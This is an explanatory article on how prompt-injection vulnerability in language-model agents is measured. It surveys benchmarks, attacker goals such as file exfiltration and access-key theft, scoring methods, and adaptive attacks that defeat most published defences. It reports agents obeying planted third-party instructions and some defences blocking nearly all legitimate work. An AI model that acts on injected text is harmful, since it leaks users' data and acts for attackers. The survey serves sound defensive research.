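# How vulnerability to prompt injection is measured in language model agents

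## What prompt injection is and what a test of it consists of

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts text into material the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the text gets the model to act for the attacker instead of the user. The damage depends on what the software can do. A translation program may produce nonsense, while an assistant with access to a mailbox may send private files to a stranger, which security specialists call exfiltration.

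Simon Willison, a software developer, introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He borrowed it from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name or an address. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, blames both attacks on programmers joining trusted instructions and untrusted input in one string of text. Databases now have a dependable remedy for this but language models do not, so the practical question about any given system is how often the attack works.

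### How planted text reaches the model

The systems most at risk are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, and reading the results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop. A system message from the developer sets out the agent's role and lists its tools, and the user's request follows. The model writes its reasoning, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model rereads in full before its next step. The loop repeats until the task is complete or the software reaches a stopping condition.

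However, the model's only input is a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Before each step, the agent software converts the conversation into such a sequence using a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts a role marker on each message to label its source. OpenAI's format for its downloadable gpt-oss models has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture separates the messages beyond these markers. An email fetched by a tool goes through the same computation as the user's request.

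The markers are supposed to show how much authority text has as well as where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes text under the user marker as outside input that may be hostile and needs a response. It describes text under the assistant marker as the model's own earlier output, which the model should trust and continue from, and text under the tool marker as information that should inform the answer but never be followed as a command. Developers train models to respect this ranking. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level in what it calls the Chain of Command, and has reported that training on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions makes models more robust to injections in tool results.

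But training of this sort makes the behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. A stranger's email can contain a request just as a user's message can, and developers have put great effort into getting models to carry out requests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database its commands separately from a visitor's input, and the database will then never run the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

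### Indirect injection, direct injection and jailbreaking

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by who carries them out. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party outside the conversation who controls something the model will read, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will score the CV.

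Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model past its safety restrictions, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. In a March 2024 post, Willison proposed that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

The distinction affects measurement. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something the developer wants to withhold from everybody, whereas an injected request may be ordinary. A mail assistant is supposed to forward files, for example, and forwarding a particular file may be wrong only because the wrong person asked for it. Willison warns that a filter trained on jailbreaks may miss such a request. The injected text also need not look like an order. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that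 the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people. A researcher therefore usually can't score an injection test by looking for forbidden content in the output, and has to establish what the agent did and on whose behalf.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection sometimes overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system message, so an injection can jailbreak them, and Willison notes that jailbreaking techniques can also break defences against injection. Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" in the wider sense, which includes jailbreaks where the user's text impersonates a more trusted role. Their paper reports one experiment with 313 harmful requests typed into a chat, and another in which an agent with command-line access summarises a hostile web page while running on a machine that holds a file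 of secrets. Both experiments produce a success rate for "prompt injection", but only the second measures the risk to a user whose agent reads text written by an attacker.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a test uses an assistant that manages a simulated mailbox, and the user asks it to summarize the day's messages. One message, sent by an outsider, contains a request to forward a file, such as a dummy budget, to an outside address. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition with a very similar set-up, in which participants wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message its user had not asked for.

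Testers first choose a model and the agent software around it. The same model may behave differently with different system instructions or tools, or with a filter that screens incoming mail. The main phase of LLMail-Inject, for example, had 40 sub-levels, each combining a model, a defence and a way of retrieving mail.

The next part of a test is the user task, which determines how the planted text reaches the model. In the easier levels of LLMail-Inject, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the attacker's email was always among them. In the harder levels, the user asked about a topic, and the assistant read the attacker's email only if it ranked high enough in a search. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) skipped this stage in *INJECAGENT*, an early benchmark, and assumed that the agent had already fetched the planted text. Their success rates therefore measure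 how often attacks work after the agent has fetched the text, without accounting for how likely it is to fetch it.

The injection point is the place in the test environment where the attacker's text goes. It should be somewhere an outsider could realistically write. Zhan and colleagues, for example, put injections in the body of a product or doctor's review, not in the field for the reviewer's name or rating. AgentDojo, a widely used simulated environment, puts them in email bodies and files.

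The attacker's goal has to be specific, and the agent has to be capable of carrying it out. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft attacker instructions, about 30% lacked some detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale. An agent would have failed to carry those out whether or not it resisted the attack, so the researchers rewrote them by hand. AgentDojo includes a control that tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when given it as a user's request.

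The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and can try. Hofer and colleagues let the attacker write outside content but not the user's request or the system message, and they assume the attacker knows the agent's tools and message format. Within those limits, they vary the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters and internal states, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as is usual with a closed model, which is available only through its developer's service. The researchers also vary how much the attacker knows about the specific situation. In the mail case, one attacker might know the exact request and the name of the budget file, while another has to write one text that works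 across many requests and mailboxes.

Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants which defence they faced and which conditions each submission had met, and did not penalise failure. They hid the system message, the exact name of the mail tool and the model's replies. An attack success rate of 5% is weaker evidence of safety if the attacker had one blind try than if the attacker had months of feedback.

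### Scoring the mail case

What remains is the success criterion, together with a measure of whether the agent still does its job. Suppose the criterion is that the budget file must arrive at the attacker's address. The assistant could then behave in any of these ways:

| What the assistant does | The attack | The user's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the messages and sends nothing | Failure | Done |
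| Summarises them and warns the user about the odd request | Failure | Done |
| Finds and opens the budget file, sends nothing, then summarises | Partial success | Done |
| Sends the outside address a message without the file, then summarises | Partial success | Done |
| Writes that it will forward the file but never calls the mail tool | Failure, despite appearances | Not done |
| Forwards the file and delivers a normal summary | Success | Done |
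| Forwards the file and stops there | Success | Not done |
| Produces garbled output | Failure, or left out of the count | Not done |

The worst row for the user is probably the one where the agent sends the file out and returns a normal summary, because nothing looks wrong. The garbled row also matters, because the measured rate depends on how such outputs are counted. Zhan and colleagues left invalid outputs out of their main rate, reasoning that they show neither resistance nor compliance, and published a second rate that includes them.

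How much partial success matters depends on the set-up. Zhan and colleagues scored data theft in two steps, fetching the data and then sending it. Their GPT-4 agent took the first step in 32.7% of the valid cases and completed both in 31.9%, so it rarely stopped halfway. In LLMail-Inject, an attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant called the mail tool with the right arguments. About 29,000 distinct submissions triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues report the tool-call rate and the end-to-end rate separately, so readers can't mistake one for the other.

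A programmatic check or an LLM judge can decide which row a run belongs to. A programmatic check is code that inspects the agent's tool calls or the state of the environment afterwards, here by looking for a sent message with the right attachment and address. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record of the run and decides whether the attack succeeded. A judge can handle goals that are hard to express in code, such as a summary slanted in somebody's favour, but it may mistake a stated intention for an act. The judge that Hofer and colleagues used to guide their attacks often predicted success where the check on the environment then found none.

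Researchers summarize the results in a few standard figures. Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Success within N attempts is the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The two can differ considerably. Suppose researchers write 20 versions of the mail case and make four attempts on each, and four of the 80 attempts succeed. The attack success rate is 5%. If all four successes fall on one version, success within four attempts is also 5%, but if they fall on four different versions, it is 20%. Depending on the study, an attempt can be another run of the same text or, as in the work of Hofer and colleagues, a new search for a text that works.

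Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack present. This helps them avoid mistaking incompetence for security, since an assistant that can't operate its mail tool can't use it to leak the budget. Hofer and colleagues suspect that limited ability may explain why Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model, resisted attacks better than the similarly sized Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

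### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers apply this design in different ways. Scripted benchmarks run the same prewritten attack texts on every model, which makes the models easy to compare. Automated attackers and human competitors adapt their texts to how the target or its defences behave. Some studies examine open-weight models with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal states. Others test for transfer by taking an attack developed on one model and trying it unchanged on another, often a closed one. Further evidence comes from developers' published tests of their own products and from recorded attacks on products already in use.

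Results for the same model can differ between these sources, which vary in how hard and how often the attacker tries, whether a filter stands between the planted text and the model, and how much of the attack has to work before it counts as a success. On earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their competition on it, 32% succeeded. The earlier benchmarks typically held between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from templates, whereas the competition's attacks came from 839 people who could keep revising their emails. These people had not been working against SecAlign, so even the 32% rate comes from attacks that were not tailored to it.

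## Scripted benchmarks in simulated environments

A scripted benchmark usually runs its fixed attacks inside a simulated mailbox, shop, bank or code repository, so that no real data is at risk. Researchers build the benchmark by listing things users might ask for and things attackers might want, then pairing entries from the two lists. For each pair, the agent receives the user's request and, while working on it, comes across text written to achieve the attacker's goal. The wording around that goal comes from a fixed template.

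Pairing every user request with every attacker goal produces many test cases from little writing. Ten requests for a mail assistant and six attacker goals give 60 cases. But an agent that refuses one of the six goals will resist all ten cases that use it, so the number of cases overstates how many different attacks the researchers have tried.

### The first benchmarks for agents

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, making 1,054 cases. Each request needs a different tool, and each tool returns something an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or a web page. Thirty of the attacker instructions do direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. The test has no working tools. A direct-harm attack succeeds as soon as the agent calls the harmful tool. In the data theft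 cases, GPT-4 makes up the tool's reply so that the test can check whether the agent then sends the data to the attacker.

Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents. Most used the ReAct format, in which a prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning, choose an action and then read the result. Attacks succeeded against the ReAct version of GPT-4 in 23.6% of valid cases and against Llama2-70B in 84.6%. The rates were much lower for versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use, at 6.6% and 3.8%. The researchers then ran the cases again with the same emphatic sentence added before every attacker instruction. The rate for ReAct GPT-4 roughly doubled to 47.0%, while the rate for Claude-2 fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. These models are long out of date, but the results still show that one sentence in an attack can change both the success rates and how the models rank.

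InjecAgent starts each case after the agent has fetched the planted text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the agent do the whole task. It has four environments (an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools in total. The environments are stateful, meaning that a sent email stays sent and a payment changes the balance. The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, only within the same environment, which gives 629 cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking.

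Every user task and every attacker goal in AgentDojo has its own programmatic check. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over an LLM judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. For each user task, they recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it, which let them plant the attacker's text where the agent would read it.

AgentDojo tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Cohere. None solved more than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. The paper's introduction puts attack success against the best agents below 25%, which is the figure people tend to repeat. However, its more detailed experiments on GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models in the test, give 47.7% for the standard attack text. The rate also varies widely between environments. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, though these cover only five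 attacker goals. The rate may be so high there because the attacker controls a large share of what the tools return.

In AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even after accepting them. If so, some of the low attack success rates reflect inability to complete the attacker's task rather than resistance to injection.

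### Diversion and completion

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, measured this clumsiness by scoring each attack twice. They ran web-browsing agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could do only what any account holder can do, such as opening an issue or writing a post. There were 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the account and sending an access key to an outside server. The user's tasks were deliberately easy, such as adding a comment. Combining the attacker goals and user tasks with two ways of presenting the planted text gave 84 cases.

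For the intermediate score, an LLM judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. For the end-to-end score, code checked whether the site had ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Depending on the model and set-up, attacks diverted the agent in about 17% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. Both maximums came from OpenAI's o1. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a system message warning it about instructions in web pages, was diverted in half of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 3.6% (3 of 84).

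Evtimov and colleagues traced GPT-4o's runs by hand. In nearly half of them, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. Later it often clicked on unrelated parts of the page or returned to the user's request. Most of the attacker goals required several correct steps in a row, which these agents also struggled with when there was no attack. They completed between 2% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) and 21% (o1) of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. The researchers called the result "security through incompetence" and warned that this protection might fade as agents improved. The agent that completed the most ordinary tasks, o1, also completed the most attacker goals.

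In *Who Pays the Price?*, Zihao Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark set in an online shop, and varied where an agent called BrowserUse started. Attacks meant to induce a purchase succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started on the shop's home page and had to find its own way to the planted text, and 97.2% of the time when it started at that text. After looking through the runs, the researchers think the gap comes from agents that failed before they reached the attack. If so, incompetence still lowered the measured rate, but only by keeping some agents away from the text. A more reliable agent would reach it more often, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound for more capable agents.

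### Longer work with more places to hide text

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents outside the online shop, on longer tasks and against several kinds of attack. Its 40 tasks are jobs a programmer might give an agent with command-line access, such as fixing a bug, sorting files or deploying an application. The agent works inside a sealed container and issues one command per turn. Of the 56 attacks, eleven steal data, and the rest tamper with data, give the attacker more access, sabotage the system's safeguards or bring in compromised software.

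INFUSE also has more kinds of injection point than the earlier benchmarks. The planted text can be in a file's name or contents, a configuration file, an archive, or terminal output from the agent's own commands. Not every attack fits every job, so the benchmark uses fewer than the 2,240 possible pairs of its 40 jobs and 56 attacks. The researchers collected 26,220 runs without added defences across 19 models, but the number per model varied widely, with 94 for one Gemini preview and nearly 2,000 for some open-weight models.

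On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to an LLM judge, and 15.4% according to programmatic checks. The table gives the judge's figures for seven of the models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | User's job done, no attack | User's job done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
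| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

The lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the least trustworthy. Nguyen and colleagues capped the cost of each run, which cut many of that model's runs short, and they say the figure shouldn't be read as robustness. The programmatic checks gave 11.4% for the same model.

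GPT-5 finished the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs, yet more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded. When the researchers read its runs, they found that it often mistook planted instructions for a normal prerequisite of the job and carried them out. GPT-5.4 completed the same share of jobs as GPT-5 when nobody was attacking, but attacks on it succeeded about half as often, so ability can't explain the difference. For agents at this level, which their developers have already superseded, an attack's success seems to depend little on the agent's competence and mainly on whether it takes up the planted instruction.

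Larger models weren't consistently more resistant either. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than the smaller ones, but among the Qwen2.5 models the larger one did worse. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent usually just didn't act on it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried hardening the agent's instructions by explicitly telling it not to follow instructions it finds in outside material. Mean attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The starting rate was nearly three times the benchmark's average because the researchers ran this test on 20 attacks and at most ten jobs where agents had proved most vulnerable, and they warn against applying the 44-point drop to the whole benchmark. With the hardened instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's job completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8.6, while Gemma-3-12B's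 fell by 16.9. Evtimov and colleagues had also found in WASP that a warning in the system message cut one GPT-4o agent's diversion rate from 42.9% to 22.6%. Neither result shows how well such a warning would work against an attacker who knew about it.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. The main INFUSE results come from a simple agent program called Mini-SWE-Agent. The researchers replayed 456 combinations of job and attack that had succeeded there, using the same models, in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked once. Still, a model's INFUSE rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a product built on that model.

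### Tasks that depend on outside text

In most AgentDojo tasks, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to plan its work. If the user asks it to pay a bill in a certain file, the agent knows before opening anything that it will need to read the file and then send money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence can therefore forbid every action outside the original plan, or discard anything resembling an instruction, and stop the attacks while losing very little useful work.

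Outside a benchmark, that loss can be severe. A checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the login code may arrive by email. A repository may contain a file explaining how to build the program. The agent has to follow these third-party instructions to do what the user wants.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Peiran Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and concluded that the field had largely overlooked such tasks. It introduced a benchmark, AgentPI, with five types of them, and used it to test eight defences. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Many of the defences that looked effective on older benchmarks worked by suppressing outside text. Some defences that check the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex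 work.

AgentDyn gives the clearest numbers. Li and colleagues wrote 60 user tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and paired them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. To finish any task, the agent has to replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows results for some of the defences, all tested on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

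| Defence | What it does | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool results that a detector flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | Screens tool results with another detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
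| Tool Filter | Picks the allowed tools before reading outside text | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program before reading outside text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL has a perfect security score here but completed none of the user's tasks, whereas on AgentDojo it kept successful attacks near zero and remained useful. Tool Filter was also one of the best defences on AgentDojo, where it cut attack success to 7.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues had predicted its weakness, which is that it can't work when the agent finds out which tools it needs only as it goes along. ProtectAI's detector couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and blocked nearly everything. All three would rank among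 the safest options on the right-hand column alone.

Meta SecAlign performs best overall, although its attack success rate rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0%. DRIFT is harder to judge. It keeps the rate below 1% but loses almost half of the agent's usefulness, which a bank might accept.

AgentDyn probably overstates how much defenses hurt everyday use. All of its tasks depend on outside instructions, while almost none of AgentDojo's do, and most real workloads presumably fall in between. An agent that only pays bills from a known folder might do well under CaMeL. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because otherwise many stopped and waited. This is reasonable in an automated test, but a deployed agent could ask, and a user who saw the question might catch the attack.

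### Who is harmed

The attacker's goal matters as much as the user's task. In the mail case, the attack harms the user by leaking their budget. StakeBench, by Zihao Wang and colleagues, sorts attacks on a shopping agent by whether they harm the user, a seller or the shop's platform. A planted review might get the agent to buy the wrong thing for its user. It might instead get the agent to distort a competing seller's ratings, and the user may then lose nothing and never notice.

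The benchmark has 264 cases. The researchers ran each one three times on four agents, which combined two browser programs (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) with two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 3,168 runs in all. Indirect injections succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the agent. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse, which is another reason not to treat these rates as properties of a model alone.

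Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, at 57% to 60%, and disrupted the user's own task in more than a third of runs. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in under 19% of runs, so a user who is attacked often still gets a normal-looking result. The figures for the platform are harder to interpret because the researchers labelled every indirect attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform, for example by crossing an authorisation boundary. Their finding that platform harm is nearly universal therefore follows partly from how they defined it.

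StakeBench also shows how much the attacker's goal can affect the success rate. Attacks succeeded 71% to 79% of the time when the goal was to make the agent buy a different product of the kind the user was shopping for. The rate was about 30% when the product came from another category. When the goal had nothing to do with buying, the rate was 28% in one program and 6% in the other. A benchmark whose attacker goals are mostly unrelated to the user's request will therefore make agents look safer than one whose goals resemble it.

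### What counts as exfiltration

Most of these benchmarks include data theft, but they don't all define it the same way. Benchmark designers have to decide which data is secret, where it must be sent, and how much of it must arrive for the theft to count.

Whether something is secret depends on who receives it. The mail assistant may quote the budget to its user but not to a stranger. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, handle this by having the application's policy define a permitted leakage, which is the information the agent is allowed to use and reveal. They then compare two versions of the outside material that carry the same permitted information, one with an attack in it and one without. The agent is secure to degree ε if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

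|Pr(violation with the attack) − Pr(violation without it)| ≤ ε

If ε is zero, the planted text does not change the chance of a violation. For secrets, leakage is defined as the mutual information I(S; Y | L), with the instructions and policy held fixed. This is how much an observer learns about the secret S from the agent's response Y, beyond what the permitted leakage L already reveals. Under this definition, revealing half of the budget or hinting at its size is a leak.

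The experiments in AgentSecBench can't cover every possible attacker, so they check only whether the agent leaks a planted string. Alpay and Alpay put a canary, a made-up string that appears nowhere else, into a record the user has no right to see, and count a leak if that exact string appears in the response. They pair each attacked run with a matching harmless run and subtract the harmless runs' violation rate from the attacked runs' rate, to correct for strings the model produces by chance. A canary in the response proves that the agent leaked, but a response without one may still reveal the secret, for example by saying "the budget is a little over two million."

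The results come from only two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In the confidentiality test, the canary appeared in 3 of 16 attacked runs with no defence and in 9 of 16 when labels marked the outside text as only data. It never appeared when software removed the forbidden record before the model could read it. Sixteen runs per condition are too few to show that labels make leaks more likely. The result for removing the record is more dependable, because a model is very unlikely to produce a random string it has never seen.

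Benchmarks differ on where a secret must arrive to count as leaked. AgentSecBench counts a leak when the secret appears in the agent's response, which suits a service where the person asking shouldn't know it. That rule would fail in the mail case, where the user is allowed to read the budget and the harm lies in sending it elsewhere. InjecAgent requires the agent to call a tool that sends the data to the attacker, and WASP requires the data to reach the attacker's server. These stricter rules miss an agent that collects private data but fails at the last step.

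Most benchmarks count partial leakage as a failed attack. One AgentDojo goal asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the success rate is 0%, but Debenedetti and colleagues report that it often did one of the two. In some of those runs, the agent may well have sent the personal information. The stolen data also varies in value. WASP counts one success for stealing an access key, which could let the attacker into the project, and one for stealing a list of the project's contributors, which might already be public.

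### What a low score supports, and for how long

A high success rate on fixed attacks is strong evidence of vulnerability, because the attacker only pasted in prewritten text. A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that one agent, in one piece of software, mostly resisted certain texts on certain tasks. Small changes to the text can change the result. When Debenedetti and colleagues addressed their standard attack on GPT-4o to the wrong user or the wrong model, its success rate fell from about 46% to 23%. When they instead used the best of four texts for each case, the success rate rose by roughly another 10%. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how well the attack template happens to suit it.

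Fixed attacks are still useful for comparisons over a short period. If a developer rewrites the system message and the attack success rate on the same cases drops from 40% to 5%, the new message helps against those attacks. Over longer periods, these comparisons also become less reliable, because the attacks are public and developers can train on them.

Li and colleagues suspect that this has already happened. Their 560 cases use AgentDojo's standard attack template, which was about two years old by then, and they think developers have probably trained newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, on it. They therefore based their main analysis of defences on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They offer no direct evidence about the training data. But if they are right, a newer model's low attack success rate on this template could mean that it has learned to resist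 injections in general, or only that it has learned to recognise the template. They also concede that AgentDyn's attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

Of the 37 attack papers that Peiran Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 use automated search to find effective injection text, but researchers still test most defences against handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues say this creates a "false sense of security".

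The models and tasks go out of date too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku before Nguyen and colleagues could measure how well it worked without an attack, so nobody can now complete that row of their results. WASP's low completion rates were measured on agents that failed about 80% or more of ordinary web tasks.

Simulated environments remain useful after the attacks first tested in them become outdated. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Researchers have since used it to run attacks that adapt to their target. The simulated bank and the code that detects a stolen payment work as well for these attacks as for the original attack template.

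## Automated attacks adapted to the target

*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can adapt to an agent, neither of which scripted benchmarks allow. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries a text, watches what the agent does and revises the text.

### The case for the strongest attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who adapts in both ways and has plenty of computing power. Developers have to commit to a defence first, and attackers can study it for as long as they like.

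The standard comes from cryptography, where designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system. A test run on that assumption measures the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker. Nasr and colleagues also don't consider a defence secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. If a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours, they say, it isn't secure in the way that good encryption is. They point out that for years researchers published defences for image classifiers at leading conferences, and others broke them with variants of simple, known attacks.

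A model that withstands one adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general-purpose automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but held out in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one particular kind of attack. The general-purpose attacker could have used that kind of attack too, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough.

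### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with four families of attack. In the search attack, a language model proposes texts, software tries them on the target and scores the results, and the model uses the highest-scoring texts to write the next batch. The reinforcement learning attack works similarly but also retrains the attacking model on its scores. The gradient attack needs the target's parameters to calculate which small changes to a text would make the desired response more likely. The fourth family consisted of human attacks, from over 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

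For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They tested eight defences in AgentDojo with the search attack and the human competitors, and the other four defences with reinforcement learning. Two of those four guard against jailbreaks, not injection, and the researchers used the gradient attack on only one of these two.

The papers that introduced the twelve defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, are defences that only change the prompt. AgentDojo's scripted attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist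 injection, rose from 5% to 96%.

These rates depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The table shows results for two models on 80 AgentDojo cases, with the search allowed up to 800 tries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, scripted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, scripted | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
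| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its zero success rate against the defended model is not evidence that any of the defences work. Even an ineffective defence would get a perfect score if it were tested only on this model and template.

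Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their results support this more strongly for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for GPT-5 Mini, on which Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard did best among the filters, but it reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

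The researchers warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because they used the benchmarks chosen in each original paper and didn't run every attack on every defence. In AgentSecBench, Alpay and Alpay instead gave every defence the same attack with the same limits, since a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. But a fixed attack can't show how well a defence works against someone who has studied it, so anyone choosing between two defences would want both kinds of result.

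In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare the search directly with people. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, since up to about 500 of them worked on a scenario and the search was run only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

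Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL and Tool Filter. In most of the selected cases, attacks on these defences would fail automatically, because the planted text arrives too late to change the plan. The finding that none of the twelve defences held therefore applies only to prompts, training, filters and hidden checks, and not to defences that restrict what the agent can do. The main weakness of those defences in AgentDyn was that they made the agent less useful.

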